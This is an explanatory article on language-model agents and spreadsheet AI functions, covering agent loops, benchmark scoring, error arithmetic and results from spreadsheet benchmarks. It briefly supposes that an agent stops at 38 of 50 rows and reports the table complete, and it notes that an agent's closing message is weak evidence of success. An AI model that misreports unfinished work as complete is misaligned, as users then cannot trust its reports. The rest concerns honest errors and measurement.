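# Language models as autonomous agents: what has been shown in spreadsheets, web research and other work

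## What separates answering a prompt from acting as an agent

A large language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text in reply to a prompt, the text a person gives it. For the first years of wide use, most people worked with these models one exchange at a time. They wrote a prompt, read the reply and decided what to do with it. Since late 2024, companies have also sold language models as agents, which take a goal, carry out many steps with tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet program, and hand back finished work.

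The word "agent" is a poor guide to what a product does. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, reviewed products on sale and found that vendors applied the word to everything from single-step prompt-and-response systems to multi-step customer support. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compared OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A script that files someone's expenses every month meets OpenAI's definition because it accomplishes a task independently, but it doesn't meet Anthropic's because no model directs the process. The definitions below follow Anthropic's criterion, which is easier to check because it depends on whether a model controls the process.

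### Call, workflow, agent

A *prompt-response call* is one request to a model and one reply. Nothing further happens unless a person or a script makes it happen.

A *fixed workflow* is a series of model calls whose order a person set in advance. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, describes these as "predefined code paths". *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, counts conditional branches and retries after an error as part of a fixed workflow if developers wrote them in beforehand. The model may do skilled work within a step, but it does not determine the overall path.

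An *agent* is a model that chooses its next action from what it has seen so far and decides when to stop.

There are cases in between. Mitchell and colleagues arrange systems on a scale. At the bottom, the model has no effect on the flow of the program. Higher up, it picks between two branches that a developer wrote, or picks a tool and the inputs to it. Higher still, it controls whether the program takes another step at all, and that is roughly where a workflow becomes an agent. (At the top of their scale the model writes and runs new code of its own.)

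Answering a prompt and acting as an agent can look the same from outside. OpenAI offers developers two ways to connect a model to the web, both of which take a single request. In the older one, the model always searches before it replies. In the newer one, the model decides whether to search, and it can repeatedly search, open pages and look for text within them before it replies. Microsoft offers a similar choice between "web search without reasoning", which forwards the user's query straight to the search tool, and "agentic search", in which the model decides whether to keep searching.

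### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. When the user types a request, the program around the model combines it with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends the result to the model as a prompt. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the previous prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool request, which ends the turn and returns control to the user.

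The model runs nothing in this arrangement and keeps no memory between calls, so Codex sends the whole history each time. The history can get long, since one turn may contain hundreds of tool calls. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its *context window*), so when the history grows too large, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Late in a long task, an agent may therefore be working from a condensed record of its earlier steps.

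Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, write the same loop as a formula, for an agent that can only read the web. It has three possible actions:

$$A = \{\text{search}, \text{fetch}, \text{stop}\}$$

At step $t$ it chooses among them on the basis of its history:

$$h_t = (q,\; o_{1:t},\; a_{1:t-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $t$ counts the steps, $a_{1:t-1}$ is all the actions taken before this step, and $o_{1:t}$ is all the observations so far, meaning what the search engine or the web returned. There is one more observation than there are actions, so $o_1$ must be what the agent sees before it acts. A *search* sends a query and returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a short snippet. A *fetch* takes an address and returns the page's content. *Stop* ends the run, and the agent gives its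 answer with the evidence it collected.

The formula for $h_t$ leaves out how the agent chooses. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, supply that part. Without the reasoning text that they attach to each action, and in the notation above, it reads:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

The *policy* $\pi$ assigns a probability to each possible action given the history, and $\sim$ means that the action is drawn from those probabilities. The same agent can therefore take different paths on two runs of the same question, so one successful run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

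In a fixed workflow, the developer's code takes the place of $\pi$. A prompt-response call has no loop. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats it as a degenerate agent, limited to one model call and no outside actions.

### One table, made three ways

Suppose the sales manager of an industrial refrigeration firm wants a table of 50 food manufacturers with four facts on each: head office, number of employees, latest annual revenue and number of plants. The table has 200 cells to fill.

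The manager could put a model call in every cell. She types the 50 names down the side and the four headings across the top, writes one formula that joins a name and a heading into a prompt, and copies it into all 200 cells. An early spreadsheet function built on OpenAI's GPT-3 worked like this, and Google's AI function in Sheets can too. Each call runs without access to the other replies, so if two companies share a name, a row may list the head office of one and the revenue of the other. Without a search tool, the model relies on what it retained from training, so the latest revenue may be several years old. Google (2025) has since connected its function to Google Search, which helps with stale figures. The manager still has to pick the companies and the facts, and notice when a row looks odd.

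A programmer could instead write a fixed workflow with a search step. For each cell, the script fills in a search template, collects the top five results and passes their text to a model, which is told to copy out the figure and its source. A second model call checks that the figure appears in the text. If the search finds nothing, the script tries one other template before leaving the cell blank. The script handles every cell the same way, and Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks because they are predictable. But suppose a competitor bought one of the companies in the spring, and its revenue now appears only within the parent's accounts. The script has no branch for mergers, so it enters the parent's revenue or leaves the cell blank. The second call doesn't catch the wrong figure, because that figure does appear in the text.

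In the agent's version, the manager says only that the firm wants the table to show which food manufacturers to approach first. She gives the agent a search tool and an empty workbook. The agent must decide what counts as a food manufacturer, which 50 to include and which four facts would help. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a test of this kind of table-building, divides the job into finding the right rows and filling in the columns, but it supplies the column headings, which the manager has not done. The agent might open a trade directory, find that it mixes in distributors, and look for a better one. It might decide that the number of cold stores matters more than the head office. For the company with the new owner, it might look for the right division in the parent's annual report. It might also stop at 38 rows and report that the table is complete. Yu and colleagues include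 premature stopping in their catalogue of search errors.

All three methods may produce the same table, so someone who sees only the table cannot tell how much of the work the model did.

### Four questions to ask of a demonstration

The differences between the three versions come down to four questions, which apply just as well to a product video or a published test.

| | Call in every cell | Fixed workflow | Agent |
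|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the steps? | The manager | The programmer, before the run | The model, during the run |
| Where did the information come from? | Training, or a search built into the function | Results of template searches | Pages the model chose to open |
| Who checked the result? | The manager, if anyone | A second model call, for one kind of error | The model, unless the manager reads the table |
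| What could the system change? | The text in its own cell | The cells the script writes to | Whatever its tools can reach |

One cannot always tell from the software who chose the steps. If a prompt lists which pages to open and in what order, the person who wrote it planned the work, even if an agent carries it out. The same is true of a person who redirects the agent halfway through.

The citations under an answer may not show everywhere the information came from. OpenAI's search tool can return a separate, often longer, list of every address the model consulted. The full list is more useful for judging what the model did, because finding an answer already written on a page is different from working it out.

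*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can make a capable agent pause for the user's feedback at regular intervals, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. A person's presence in a demonstration therefore doesn't show that the model is weak, but it does mean that both the person and the model contributed to the result. An agent's closing message is little evidence that it completed the task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a booking, where the test of success is whether the reservation exists in the database.

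A system's *action space* determines what it could change. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines this as everything the agent can reach through its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. An agent that can only search, fetch and stop can mislead the manager with a bad table. If the same model had access to her email account, it could write to all 50 companies before she noticed that a dozen of them are distributors.

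### What a score measures

The program around the model, which appeared above as the part of Codex that runs the tools, is the *harness*. Some papers say *scaffold*. It decides what the model sees, which tools it may call, where it stores its notes and when it has to stop. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that an update to the harness can fundamentally alter an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) goes further: the same model can look competent in one harness and helpless in another. A score for an agent is therefore a score for a model and a harness together, and a comparison between two models means little if each ran in a different one. (An *evaluation harness* is something else, the software that runs the tests and records the grades.)

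Scores come in two main kinds. A *strict score* is the share of tasks in which everything required is right. A *partial score* gives credit for the parts of a task that are right. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that explore unfamiliar software, has compact formulas for both. If $s_i$ is the credit for task $i$, from 0 to 1, and there are $N$ tasks, then

$$\text{partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \qquad\qquad \text{strict} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$$

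where $\mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}$ equals 1 for a task with full credit and 0 for any other.

Partial-credit and strict scores can differ widely. The manager's table has 198 of its 200 cells right, with the two errors in different rows. It scores 99% by cells and 96% by rows, since 48 of the 50 companies are fully correct. It scores zero under strict scoring, which requires every cell to be right. If each cell has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect table is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%.

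Partial-credit and pass-or-fail scores suit different purposes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long tasks on a desktop computer, gives partial credit at an average of about 27 checkpoints per task, because pass-or-fail scoring treats an agent that did nothing the same as one that missed only the last verification step. That makes partial credit useful for measuring progress, but a manager who has to find the two wrong cells among 200 may care more about the strict score. A score's label doesn't always show which kind it is. *Work2Skill* (2026) notes that the official reporting script for OSWorld, the family of tests that includes OSWorld 2.0, prints an average of partial scores under the name "success rate".

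Some work has no single right answer, so graders use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a person or a model checks the work against. A rubric for the manager's table might require that every company makes food, every figure has a source and all revenues refer to the same year. The work may pass only if it meets every criterion, or it may get partial credit for the share it meets, perhaps with weights. Anthropic warns that vague criteria produce inconsistent judgments, and advises developers to compare a model's grades frequently with those of human experts. The model graders in *OSWorld 2.0* use only yes-or-no checklists.

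### Why forecasts need the distinction

When a model answers an exam question, people do much of the job for it. Someone chooses the problem and makes sure it has an answer, and someone else grades the reply. A manager gives the same help when she types the names and headings into a spreadsheet and checks the rows the model fills in. A model working unsupervised doesn't have this help, and a test of answers doesn't measure how well it would manage without it. Good answers to expert questions are therefore not enough for a forecaster to infer that the model will soon do the expert's job.

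Longer tasks are also harder. Yu and colleagues describe agents, unlike single exchanges, as prone to cascading errors because each step builds on earlier ones. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

An agent can, though, notice a bad result and go back, as the one in the example did with the trade directory, so multiplying error rates step by step does not show that long tasks are hopeless. It can also look up what the bare model does not know, so it may work well with a search tool even if the model scores poorly on questions answered from memory. Accuracy on single answers could overstate or understate how well an agent works unsupervised, and finding out which requires testing it on the work itself.

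## Prompts in spreadsheet cells

A spreadsheet function that calls a language model looks like any other formula. The user types a prompt into it, and the model's reply appears in the cell a few seconds later. *GPT3() function for Google Sheets* (Iaconelli, 2022) provides a script of a few dozen lines that does this with OpenAI's GPT-3.

The script sends the prompt and a few settings to OpenAI, along with a key that identifies the user's account. OpenAI runs the model and sends back a reply, and the script puts the text in the cell. One setting limits the reply to 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) unless the user asks for more. Another, the *temperature*, controls how random the model's choice of words is. Iaconelli set it to 0.7, so the same formula can produce different replies on different runs. The script doesn't check whether the reply is true.

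Most useful prompts also include something from the sheet. A company with a column of customer complaints might use this formula:

`=GPT3("Is this complaint about delivery, damage or billing? " & A2)`

The & sign joins the instruction to the text in cell A2. When the user copies the formula down the column, the spreadsheet changes A2 to A3, A4 and so on, so a column of a thousand complaints produces a thousand separate calls to the model.

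### Facts from the model's memory

In July 2020 Paul Katsen, who worked at Twitter, posted a demonstration that he called "the spreadsheet function to rule them all". In it, GPT-3 filled in columns of facts about US states. *Next Generation AI*, a video course on GPT-3, describes a demonstration of this kind step by step. The sheet already contains the populations of four states. The user adds Michigan and enters the function in its empty population cell, with the four finished rows as input. GPT-3 infers from the pattern that Michigan's population is missing and supplies a number.

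The finished rows show the model what kind of answer the user wants, but they contain nothing about Michigan, so the number has to come from what the model retained from training. In Katsen's demonstration, the model gave Michigan's population as 10.3 million and the year Alaska became a state as 1906. Heaven (2020), a journalist at MIT Technology Review, pointed out in *This know-it-all AI learns by reading the entire web nonstop* that Michigan has never had 10.3 million people and that Alaska became a state in 1959.

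The two errors a journalist picked out show how hard such errors are to spot when reading down a column. The model's figure for Michigan was only about 2% too high, since the 2020 census counted about 10.08 million people there. Its year for Alaska was much further off but still believable, since Oklahoma became a state in 1907. Two hand-picked errors don't give an error rate, though, and neither would the correct cells if Katsen chose states that worked well.

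That September, a developer who goes by garethdmm released an add-on for Google Sheets that needed even less from the user. The user types the row and column headings of an empty table, and the script asks GPT-3 roughly "What is the [column_heading] of [row_heading]?" once for every cell (garethdmm, 2020, *Spreadsheet Magic*). The sample tables covered nations, scientists and sports, with wrong or doubtful answers in red. On what garethdmm called anecdotal evidence, the tool was very often right about numbers and could give reasonable answers even for "the closest friends of famous scientists". Someone had to know or look up the answers to decide which cells to mark red, and a user would have to do the same for a new table.

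### One instruction for many rows

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, was meanwhile building a research assistant called Elicit on GPT-3. In December 2020, *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* (jungofthewon, 2020) invited people to try it. Users could create an "action" without writing code, by giving a few examples of inputs and desired outputs. Elicit would then apply the action to thousands of publications, datasets or other items. Ready-made actions included finding relevant datasets and breaking a vague question into more concrete ones.

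Ought also used GPT-3 on spreadsheets. In a comment, its chief operating officer, jungofthewon, gave the example of classifying each entity in "Column A" as a non-profit, a government entity or a company. This can depend on memory as much as Katsen's populations did. For example, the RAND Corporation is a non-profit, but that can't be worked out from its name.

One idea at Ought was to catch mistakes by checking whether the model's answers were consistent. If GPT-3 had classified Harvard as a "center for innovation", a program could ask it why, ask whether the same reason applied to Microsoft, and then ask directly whether Microsoft was a center for innovation. Conflicting answers would suggest a mistake. Jungofthewon didn't expect Ought to build this soon. It would have caught only some errors, because a model that has learned a wrong fact can repeat it consistently.

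In the longer term, Ought hoped to help with systematic reviews, in which researchers collect all the studies on a question. Two people typically screen between 1,000 and 10,000 papers by title and abstract, then read about 50 in full to decide which to include. Ought wanted GPT-3 to skip both stages and still do as well as two experts who had read every paper in full. The announcement of Elicit included demonstrations of the tool but no measurements of its accuracy.

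By 2022 people with very little programming skill were making their own cell functions. In September of that year fabianstelzer (2022), a Twitter user who said he didn't write code, had GPT-3 write a script that called GPT-3 from a Google sheet. He then had the model write a more general version that worked as a function anywhere in the sheet. Iaconelli's script credits fabianstelzer's post as its inspiration.

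A research group at Carleton University adapted an online tutorial to speed up work that had taken them several months. They put the full text of one article in each cell, and a script added a prompt asking GPT-3 to pick out the most important subjects, verbs and objects. They found that the method worked, though it could make mistakes. Because the article was in the cell, the model didn't have to rely on its training for facts about the topic. Unlike users of Katsen's sheet, a researcher who doubted a result could compare it with the text.

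### Built-in functions in Excel and Google Sheets

The two main spreadsheet companies later built such functions into their own products, but they have since made different decisions about them. Microsoft announced a COPILOT function for Excel in August 2025 and released it only to people in its preview programmes. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft is dropping its Excel Copilot function after only a year* (2026), Microsoft planned a full launch for January 2027. Instead it withdrew the function on 14 September 2026, a month after giving notice in *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026).

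Microsoft directed those users to the Copilot side pane, a chat window beside the sheet, which it said offers many of the same capabilities. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* (2026) disputes that this is a replacement. A formula recalculates when its inputs change, and anyone who opens the workbook can see it, whereas a person has to read a chat answer, judge it and paste it in. The chat pane is less convenient, but reading and judging the answer is also a check, which is easy to skip when a formula is copied down a thousand rows. Microsoft said it dropped the function to streamline Copilot in Excel, while Office Watch guesses that the reasons were cost, legal risk and security. Excel users who still want a model in a cell can install an add-in such as GPT for Excel.

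Google's equivalent, the AI function in Sheets, is still available. Google (2025) introduced it in June 2025 and connected it to Google Search that October. The user types a prompt, names a range of cells if the prompt refers to any, and clicks a button to generate the text.

| | Iaconelli's `GPT3()`, 2022 | Excel's `COPILOT()`, final version | Google Sheets' `AI()` |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the model draw on? | The prompt and its training | Also the cells in the formula and the web | Also the range in the formula and Google Search |
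| Can it see the rest of the workbook? | No | No | No |
| How many cells at a time? | The script sets no limit | 100 calculations every 10 minutes | The first 350 selected cells, with further usage limits |
| When does a reply change? | When the formula runs again | When the formula recalculates | When the user clicks to refresh it |

Web access greatly expanded what these functions could reasonably do. An earlier version of Microsoft's documentation warned that the model had no internet access and no information from June 2024 or later. A user who asked for a company's latest revenue would have been relying on the model's training data, as Katsen did. The final version could search the web, but Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* lists references to the sources as "coming soon". Google shows the web sources behind a reply only to users in its experimental and beta programmes. For everyone else,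 a figure from a web page looks the same as one from the model's training data.

Volume limits matter more for long lists. At one call per row, processing 10,000 complaints would have taken more than 16 hours in Excel. In Sheets, it would take 29 separate selections if the user stayed within Google's other limits. Excel's function could also reduce the number of calls by taking a whole range at once and returning a column of answers.

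Microsoft recommended its function for tasks where "deterministic accuracy is not required", such as summarising feedback or tagging comments. It told users to use ordinary formulas for sums and Excel's lookup function, XLOOKUP, to find data in the workbook. It also advised against using the output for financial reporting, legal documents or other high-stakes work, and blocked the function in workbooks labelled confidential. Google tells users not to rely on its AI features as medical, legal, financial or other professional advice. Google's function also doesn't work inside other formulas, so users can't put it in an IF formula to make the spreadsheet act automatically on a reply.

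In April 2026, Google (2026) announced another feature, Fill with Gemini, named after its language model. If a column has at least one completed cell, the user can drag down from it and the model uses the table to fill in the rest. The user doesn't have to write a prompt for this, much as with garethdmm's 2020 add-on, but still decides what the table is for and which cells to fill. The user can also select an empty range and write a prompt for it. Google compared the feature with manual entry in a study of 95 participants on a 100-cell task. Google (2026) has since given higher usage limits to customers with its AI Expanded Access add-on.

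### What these workflows show

Hands-on tests of the Excel function suggest that it was much better at working with text already in the sheet than at supplying facts. Chris Menard Training's *Excel COPILOT Function Is Going Away* (2026) describes using it to rate the sentiment of comments, extract ZIP codes and clean up addresses. Menard, who makes Excel tutorials, found the function "very good at reading text". Office Watch's *Excel's COPILOT() Function Gets Facts Wrong* reports errors ranging from small omissions to fabrications when the testers asked for facts, but the outlet still recommended the function for classifying messy customer feedback. These are trials by individual writers, so they don't show how often the function failed.

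The examples in Ben Collins' *How to use the AI Function in Google Sheets (with 10 examples)* differ in a similar way. One formula splits messy addresses into their parts. The street and town are already in the cell, so a user can check the result at a glance. Another formula gives a company's industry sector from its stock ticker, the short code under which its shares trade. The ticker doesn't contain the sector, so the model must recall it or look it up, and a user who doesn't already know the sector must look it up to check the answer.

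With the cell functions, someone who can't program can apply one written instruction to hundreds of rows of untidy text and get usable labels, extracts or rewrites. Before language models, this usually meant reading every row or paying a programmer. The functions save considerable time or money without requiring the model to plan anything.

The sales manager from the refrigeration firm did that planning herself, though an agent working on the whole workbook might have done it for her. A well-filled table is therefore evidence that the model answered 200 small questions well, but very little evidence that it could have designed the table.

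### How errors add up

Even on those 200 questions, a high accuracy per cell leaves a surprising number of errors. Suppose that each cell has a 98% chance of being right. The figure is only an assumption, because neither Microsoft nor Google gives an accuracy rate in its documentation. The expected number of wrong cells is

$$200 \times 0.02 = 4$$

and, if the errors are independent, the chance that the table has none is

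$$0.98^{200} \approx 0.018$$

or about 1.8%. About 93% of such tables would contain between one and seven errors. A row of four cells would be entirely right about 92% of the time, so the manager should expect something wrong for about four of her 50 companies. To have an even chance of a flawless table, she would need a function that is right about 99.65% of the time. A smaller table helps less than one might hope: with 100 cells, the size of the task in Google's study, 98% accuracy gives a flawless table only about 13% of the time.

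Independence is a strong assumption here because every cell in a column has the same instruction, so if the model misunderstands it once, it may misunderstand it 50 times. Suppose a function makes no mistakes except that, in 8% of tables, it fills the whole revenue column with figures for the wrong year. It still averages four errors per table ($0.08 \times 50 = 4$) and 98% accuracy per cell, but 92% of tables are perfect and the rest have 50 wrong cells each. Real tables probably have errors of both kinds, and the manager can't tell from an average accuracy which kind she has.

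### Checking a sample of rows

Looking up all 200 facts would use up most of the time that the function saved. The manager could instead pick some rows at random and check every cell in them against a reliable source. If four of the 50 rows contain an error and she checks ten, the chance that she misses all four is

$$\frac{\binom{46}{10}}{\binom{50}{10}} \approx 0.40$$

The top of the fraction is the number of ways to pick ten rows from the 46 good ones, and the bottom is the number of ways to pick any ten. She therefore has about a 60% chance of finding at least one bad row. Checking 20 rows raises this to 88%, and she would need to check 26, more than half the table, to reach 95%.

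Checking a sample is more useful for estimating the table's error rate than for finding every mistake. If one row in ten is wrong, she should suspect that about four of the remaining 40 are wrong too, and either improve the prompt or check the rest. If all ten rows are right, the others may still contain mistakes. The ten rows contain 40 cells, and a function that is only 93% accurate would get all 40 right about one time in twenty.

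Errors that affect a whole column are the easiest to catch, because checking any row will reveal them. The manager does have to look up the figure, though, because revenue for the wrong year looks reasonable on the screen, as Michigan's 10.3 million did. Asking the same model to confirm its answer is a poor substitute, since it may repeat the mistake from memory.

Sampling works badly when the errors are concentrated in a few unusual rows. Suppose the function does well on famous companies and badly on the three that recently changed owners. A random sample of ten of the 50 rows has about a 50% chance of missing all three ($\binom{47}{10}/\binom{50}{10} \approx 0.50$), and checking the first ten rows is worse if the famous names are at the top. The manager would do better to check the rows she has reason to worry about as well as a random sample.

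The table can also change after she has checked it. Microsoft warned that its function might return different results over time for the same inputs, and suggested pasting the results back as fixed values to prevent this. With Google's function, however, a label can be out of date. If a formula joins cells into the prompt with the & sign, Sheets doesn't remind the user to refresh the reply when those cells change. Someone could correct a complaint in column A and still have the old version's label beside it.

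Checking a sample of rows can't reveal a company that is missing from the table. Here, any omission would be the manager's own, because she typed the list.

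## Agents that build and repair whole workbooks

A cell function returns text to one cell or, at most, a column, while a spreadsheet agent can open every sheet in a workbook and return a changed file. Formulas in business workbooks usually depend on one another. For example, a price on one sheet may be used to calculate revenue on another and tax on a third. An agent that edits one cell may therefore change the values in thousands of others.

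Agents of this kind include Microsoft's Agent Mode in Excel, Anthropic's Claude for Excel, and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can do similar work by running programs on the file, without a spreadsheet window open.

### From request to finished file

Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Spreadsheet-RL*, built a harness that connects a model to Microsoft Excel. In the usual order of work they prescribe, the agent searches for the relevant headings, reads small ranges around them, then plans and makes the smallest edit that will do the job. Excel recalculates, the agent reads the affected cells back, and if something is wrong it tries again before saving. It may make up to 20 read requests at once but only one change at a time, because edits can interfere with each other. Deleting row 12, for example, moves the contents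 of cell B40 to B39.

Sigurðarson (2026), in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*, gives an example from GRID, a company that sells a spreadsheet engine (the part of a spreadsheet program that calculates). A user wanted a column showing how savings grow over 39 years, with each year's deposit added to the previous total and the sum increased by that year's rate. The agent tested a formula against the open workbook, wrote it in the top cell and filled it down the column. The engine calculated all 39 rows, and the agent read the results to confirm that the growth compounded.

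Many agents have no built-in calculation engine and write the file with openpyxl, a Python library that can put a formula in a cell but can't calculate it. An agent that reads the file back finds no values in the formula cells, so it needs another program to recalculate them. That program is often LibreOffice, a free office suite, which doesn't always agree with Excel. Sigurðarson's company tested more than 100,000 formula cases, and LibreOffice matched Excel on 87.4% of them. The company sells a rival product. Its test also consists of unusual cases, so ordinary workbooks should go wrong far less often.

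Saving through LibreOffice can do subtler damage. Financial models often contain a sensitivity table, which shows how a result such as a share price changes under different assumptions. LibreOffice can save this table in a form that Excel doesn't recognise. Excel then offers to repair the file, and if the user agrees, Excel replaces the table with fixed numbers. These are correct for the assumptions at the time but don't update when the assumptions change.

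Agent Mode avoids the problem by working in Excel itself, but it then edits the live workbook. According to Microsoft's *What is Agent Mode in Excel?*, a guide to the preview version, Excel saved the agent's changes automatically, and anyone else with access to the file could see and use them. Microsoft advised people to run the agent on a copy of any important workbook.

### Small tasks from Excel forums

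*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of spreadsheet agents, uses 912 questions that people had posted on Excel forums. An agent gets the question and a workbook, and a program compares the cells the agent produces with the correct ones. In late 2025 the researchers released a smaller set of 400 tasks that experts had checked, which leaves out the most ambiguous and the simplest questions.

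By mid-2026 several systems had passed 90% on those 400 tasks. GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* reports that score for the GPT for Excel add-in and ranks it second to an agent called Tetra-Beta-2, which scored 94.25%. GRID's agent scored 91.25%.

Scores in October 2025 were much lower. Shortcut (2025), which sells an Excel agent, listed its own product at 59.25%, Microsoft's Agent Mode at 57.2% and ChatGPT Agent at 45.5%. But those results came from the original benchmark of 912 questions, on which the best score Ma and colleagues list is 70.48%. Some of the apparent rise from 59% to 94% therefore probably comes from clearer questions.

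The tasks are also small. One user wanted to round an amount to the nearest $5, rounding down when it fell exactly halfway. Another wanted to copy the rows that met any of three conditions to a second sheet. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median correct solution to these tasks has about 100 cells and ten functions on a single sheet. An agent that does a task of this size can still save an office worker an hour of frustration, but the task is closer to writing a good formula than to building a workbook.

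Near the top of the ranking, scores depend as much on luck and question wording as on skill. GPT for Work reviewed the 30 tasks its agent failed and called 19 debatable. In one, the user asked the agent to delete the blank rows above a certain cell without saying whether a row counts as blank when only its first column is empty. The company proposed 21 corrections to the benchmark, and the researchers accepted four, so it probably undercounted its agent's real errors. Of the 11 failures the company accepted as real, the agent solved seven in at least half of ten repeat runs.

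Sigurðarson reports that GRID measured this variation by running the same agent five times on 100 tasks, with the model's temperature set to zero to remove deliberate randomness. Twelve of the tasks passed in some runs and failed in others, so a lead of one or two points on this benchmark is weak evidence that one agent is better than another. All but three of the 400 tasks passed in at least one of GRID's recorded runs, but a user who gets only one attempt can't benefit from the other runs.

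Reliability is worse on harder questions. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) describes a test of 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents, in which the agent has to return an answer but not build a workbook. Each model tried each question five times. GPT-5.5 had the best average, with 66% of attempts right. Claude Opus 5 answered the most questions correctly on all five attempts, but that was only 54% of them. In 57% of the failed attempts that Artificial Analysis classified, the model had settled early on a wrong source or interpretation and stuck to it.

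### Business workbooks with hundreds of changes

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), by a team that includes some of the original researchers, tests much larger jobs. It has 321 tasks. The average workbook has 11.8 sheets, and the average task requires changes to 593.5 cells.

Twenty finance professionals spent more than 1,500 hours on the tasks. They started from complete workbooks based on company filings and other business data, then removed sections or introduced errors. The agent had to restore the missing work. Two other professionals tried each task without seeing the answer. The team began with about 400 candidate tasks and dropped about 80.

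The researchers gave eight models the same harness, with three tools: a command line where the agent can run Python, a viewer that shows each sheet's formulas and values, and a command that submits the finished file. The agent gets up to 50 turns and no internet connection. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 34.89%, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 26.79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 23.68%.

| Claude Opus 4.6 on each kind of task | Tasks | Average sheets | Average cells to change | Target cells right | Tasks fully right |
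|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial modelling | 100 | 15.3 | 1,164.5 | 89.69% | 34.00% |
| Debugging | 100 | 21.1 | 656.6 | 50.38% | 12.00% |
| Filling in a template | 97 | 1.2 | 65.7 | 91.97% | 52.58% |
| Charts | 24 | 1.7 | 88.3 | – | 62.50% |
| All | 321 | 11.8 | 593.5 | 77.20% | 34.89% |

The *target cells* are those that the agent has to change. The column for them is a partial score, averaged over tasks. The last column is a strict score for everything except charts: every cell in the finished workbook has to match the experts' version, including the cells that the agent should have left alone. For charts, a model checks an image against a list of requirements. (The paper describes the chart figure as an average pass rate, but every model's score is a whole number of twenty-fourths. That fits the rule on the benchmark's website, which counts a chart as correct if it scores above 70.)

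The financial-modelling row shows how far the two kinds of score can diverge. In the 34 workbooks that were fully right, the agent necessarily got 100% of the target cells. For the average over all 100 to be 89.69%, the other 66 must have averaged

$$\frac{100 \times 89.69 - 34 \times 100}{66} \approx 84.4\%$$

A typical failed workbook was therefore mostly right, but a 15.6% error rate still means about 180 wrong target cells in a workbook of average size. If errors occurred independently at that rate, no workbook would have been perfect, so the errors must be clustered. One wrong reference copied across a row, for example, makes the whole row wrong, along with everything that depends on it.

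In one failed task, the agent had to complete eight parts of a financial model of Procter & Gamble, including the debt-to-equity ratio. It copied the definition of debt from the formula for a neighbouring ratio and so included short-term borrowing, whereas the experts counted only long-term borrowing. The agent's ratio was about twice theirs in at least one period, and the task was marked as failed even though 88% of the target cells were right. Analysts define this ratio in more than one way, so a manager might have accepted the agent's version after a short conversation, but the strict score does not allow for alternative definitions.

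Other failures are harder to excuse. In a spreadsheet model of a bank, the agent wrote textbook formulas without checking which rows held the figures, and it got 3 of 73 target cells right. It also broke parts of the workbook that had worked before by filling in cells that other formulas required to be empty.

### Why debugging is the hardest part

In the debugging tasks, the instructions don't say where the errors are. The agent may have to find a number that a total counts twice, a formula that averages the wrong range, or figures in thousands mixed with figures in millions. Claude Opus 4.6 spent over 60% of its steps on inspection but fully repaired only 12% of the workbooks.

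An agent can find an error without fixing it, and it can introduce new errors during a repair. In a 13-sheet model of the car-repair chain Monro, the agent correctly identified three cases of double counting but fixed only two. It left the third because it grouped that error with patterns that might have been intentional. In another workbook, it had to correct the colours that distinguish typed inputs from formulas. It began correcting formulas instead, and changed −0.3 to 0.3 in a cell that needed only a different colour.

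The strict score is particularly harsh on this kind of work because an agent could fail for making a sensible improvement that the experts hadn't made. One sample instruction, for example, asks the agent to audit the file thoroughly and mentions naming conventions and breaches of best practice as possible problems. But only 50% of the target cells were right, which suggests that unrequested improvements explain just a small part of the result.

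All eight results date from March 2026. In July, Sigurðarson noted that the ranking still contained only the researchers' own runs, the best of which scored 34.9%. The benchmark is therefore a careful test of early-2026 models in one harness, and newer models may do considerably better.

### Building a model from nothing

In *MBABench*, Yen and colleagues tested more than 18 agents on a different job, building a whole workbook from a description of a business problem. The tasks come from two financial-modelling competitions and a training course for bankers. In one, a fund is considering buying a fictional company. The agent has to build linked forecasts of the company's profits, assets and cash, then calculate the fund's return over ten years. The median correct solution has about 2,600 cells, 933 functions and four sheets.

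The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro grades each workbook against a rubric that covers accuracy, formulas and format. For instance, the agent might pass for accurate final figures but fail for formulas that are too long for a manager to follow. The researchers weight the criteria and combine them into a score out of 100, so a workbook can earn partial credit. They acknowledge that any choice of weights is subjective.

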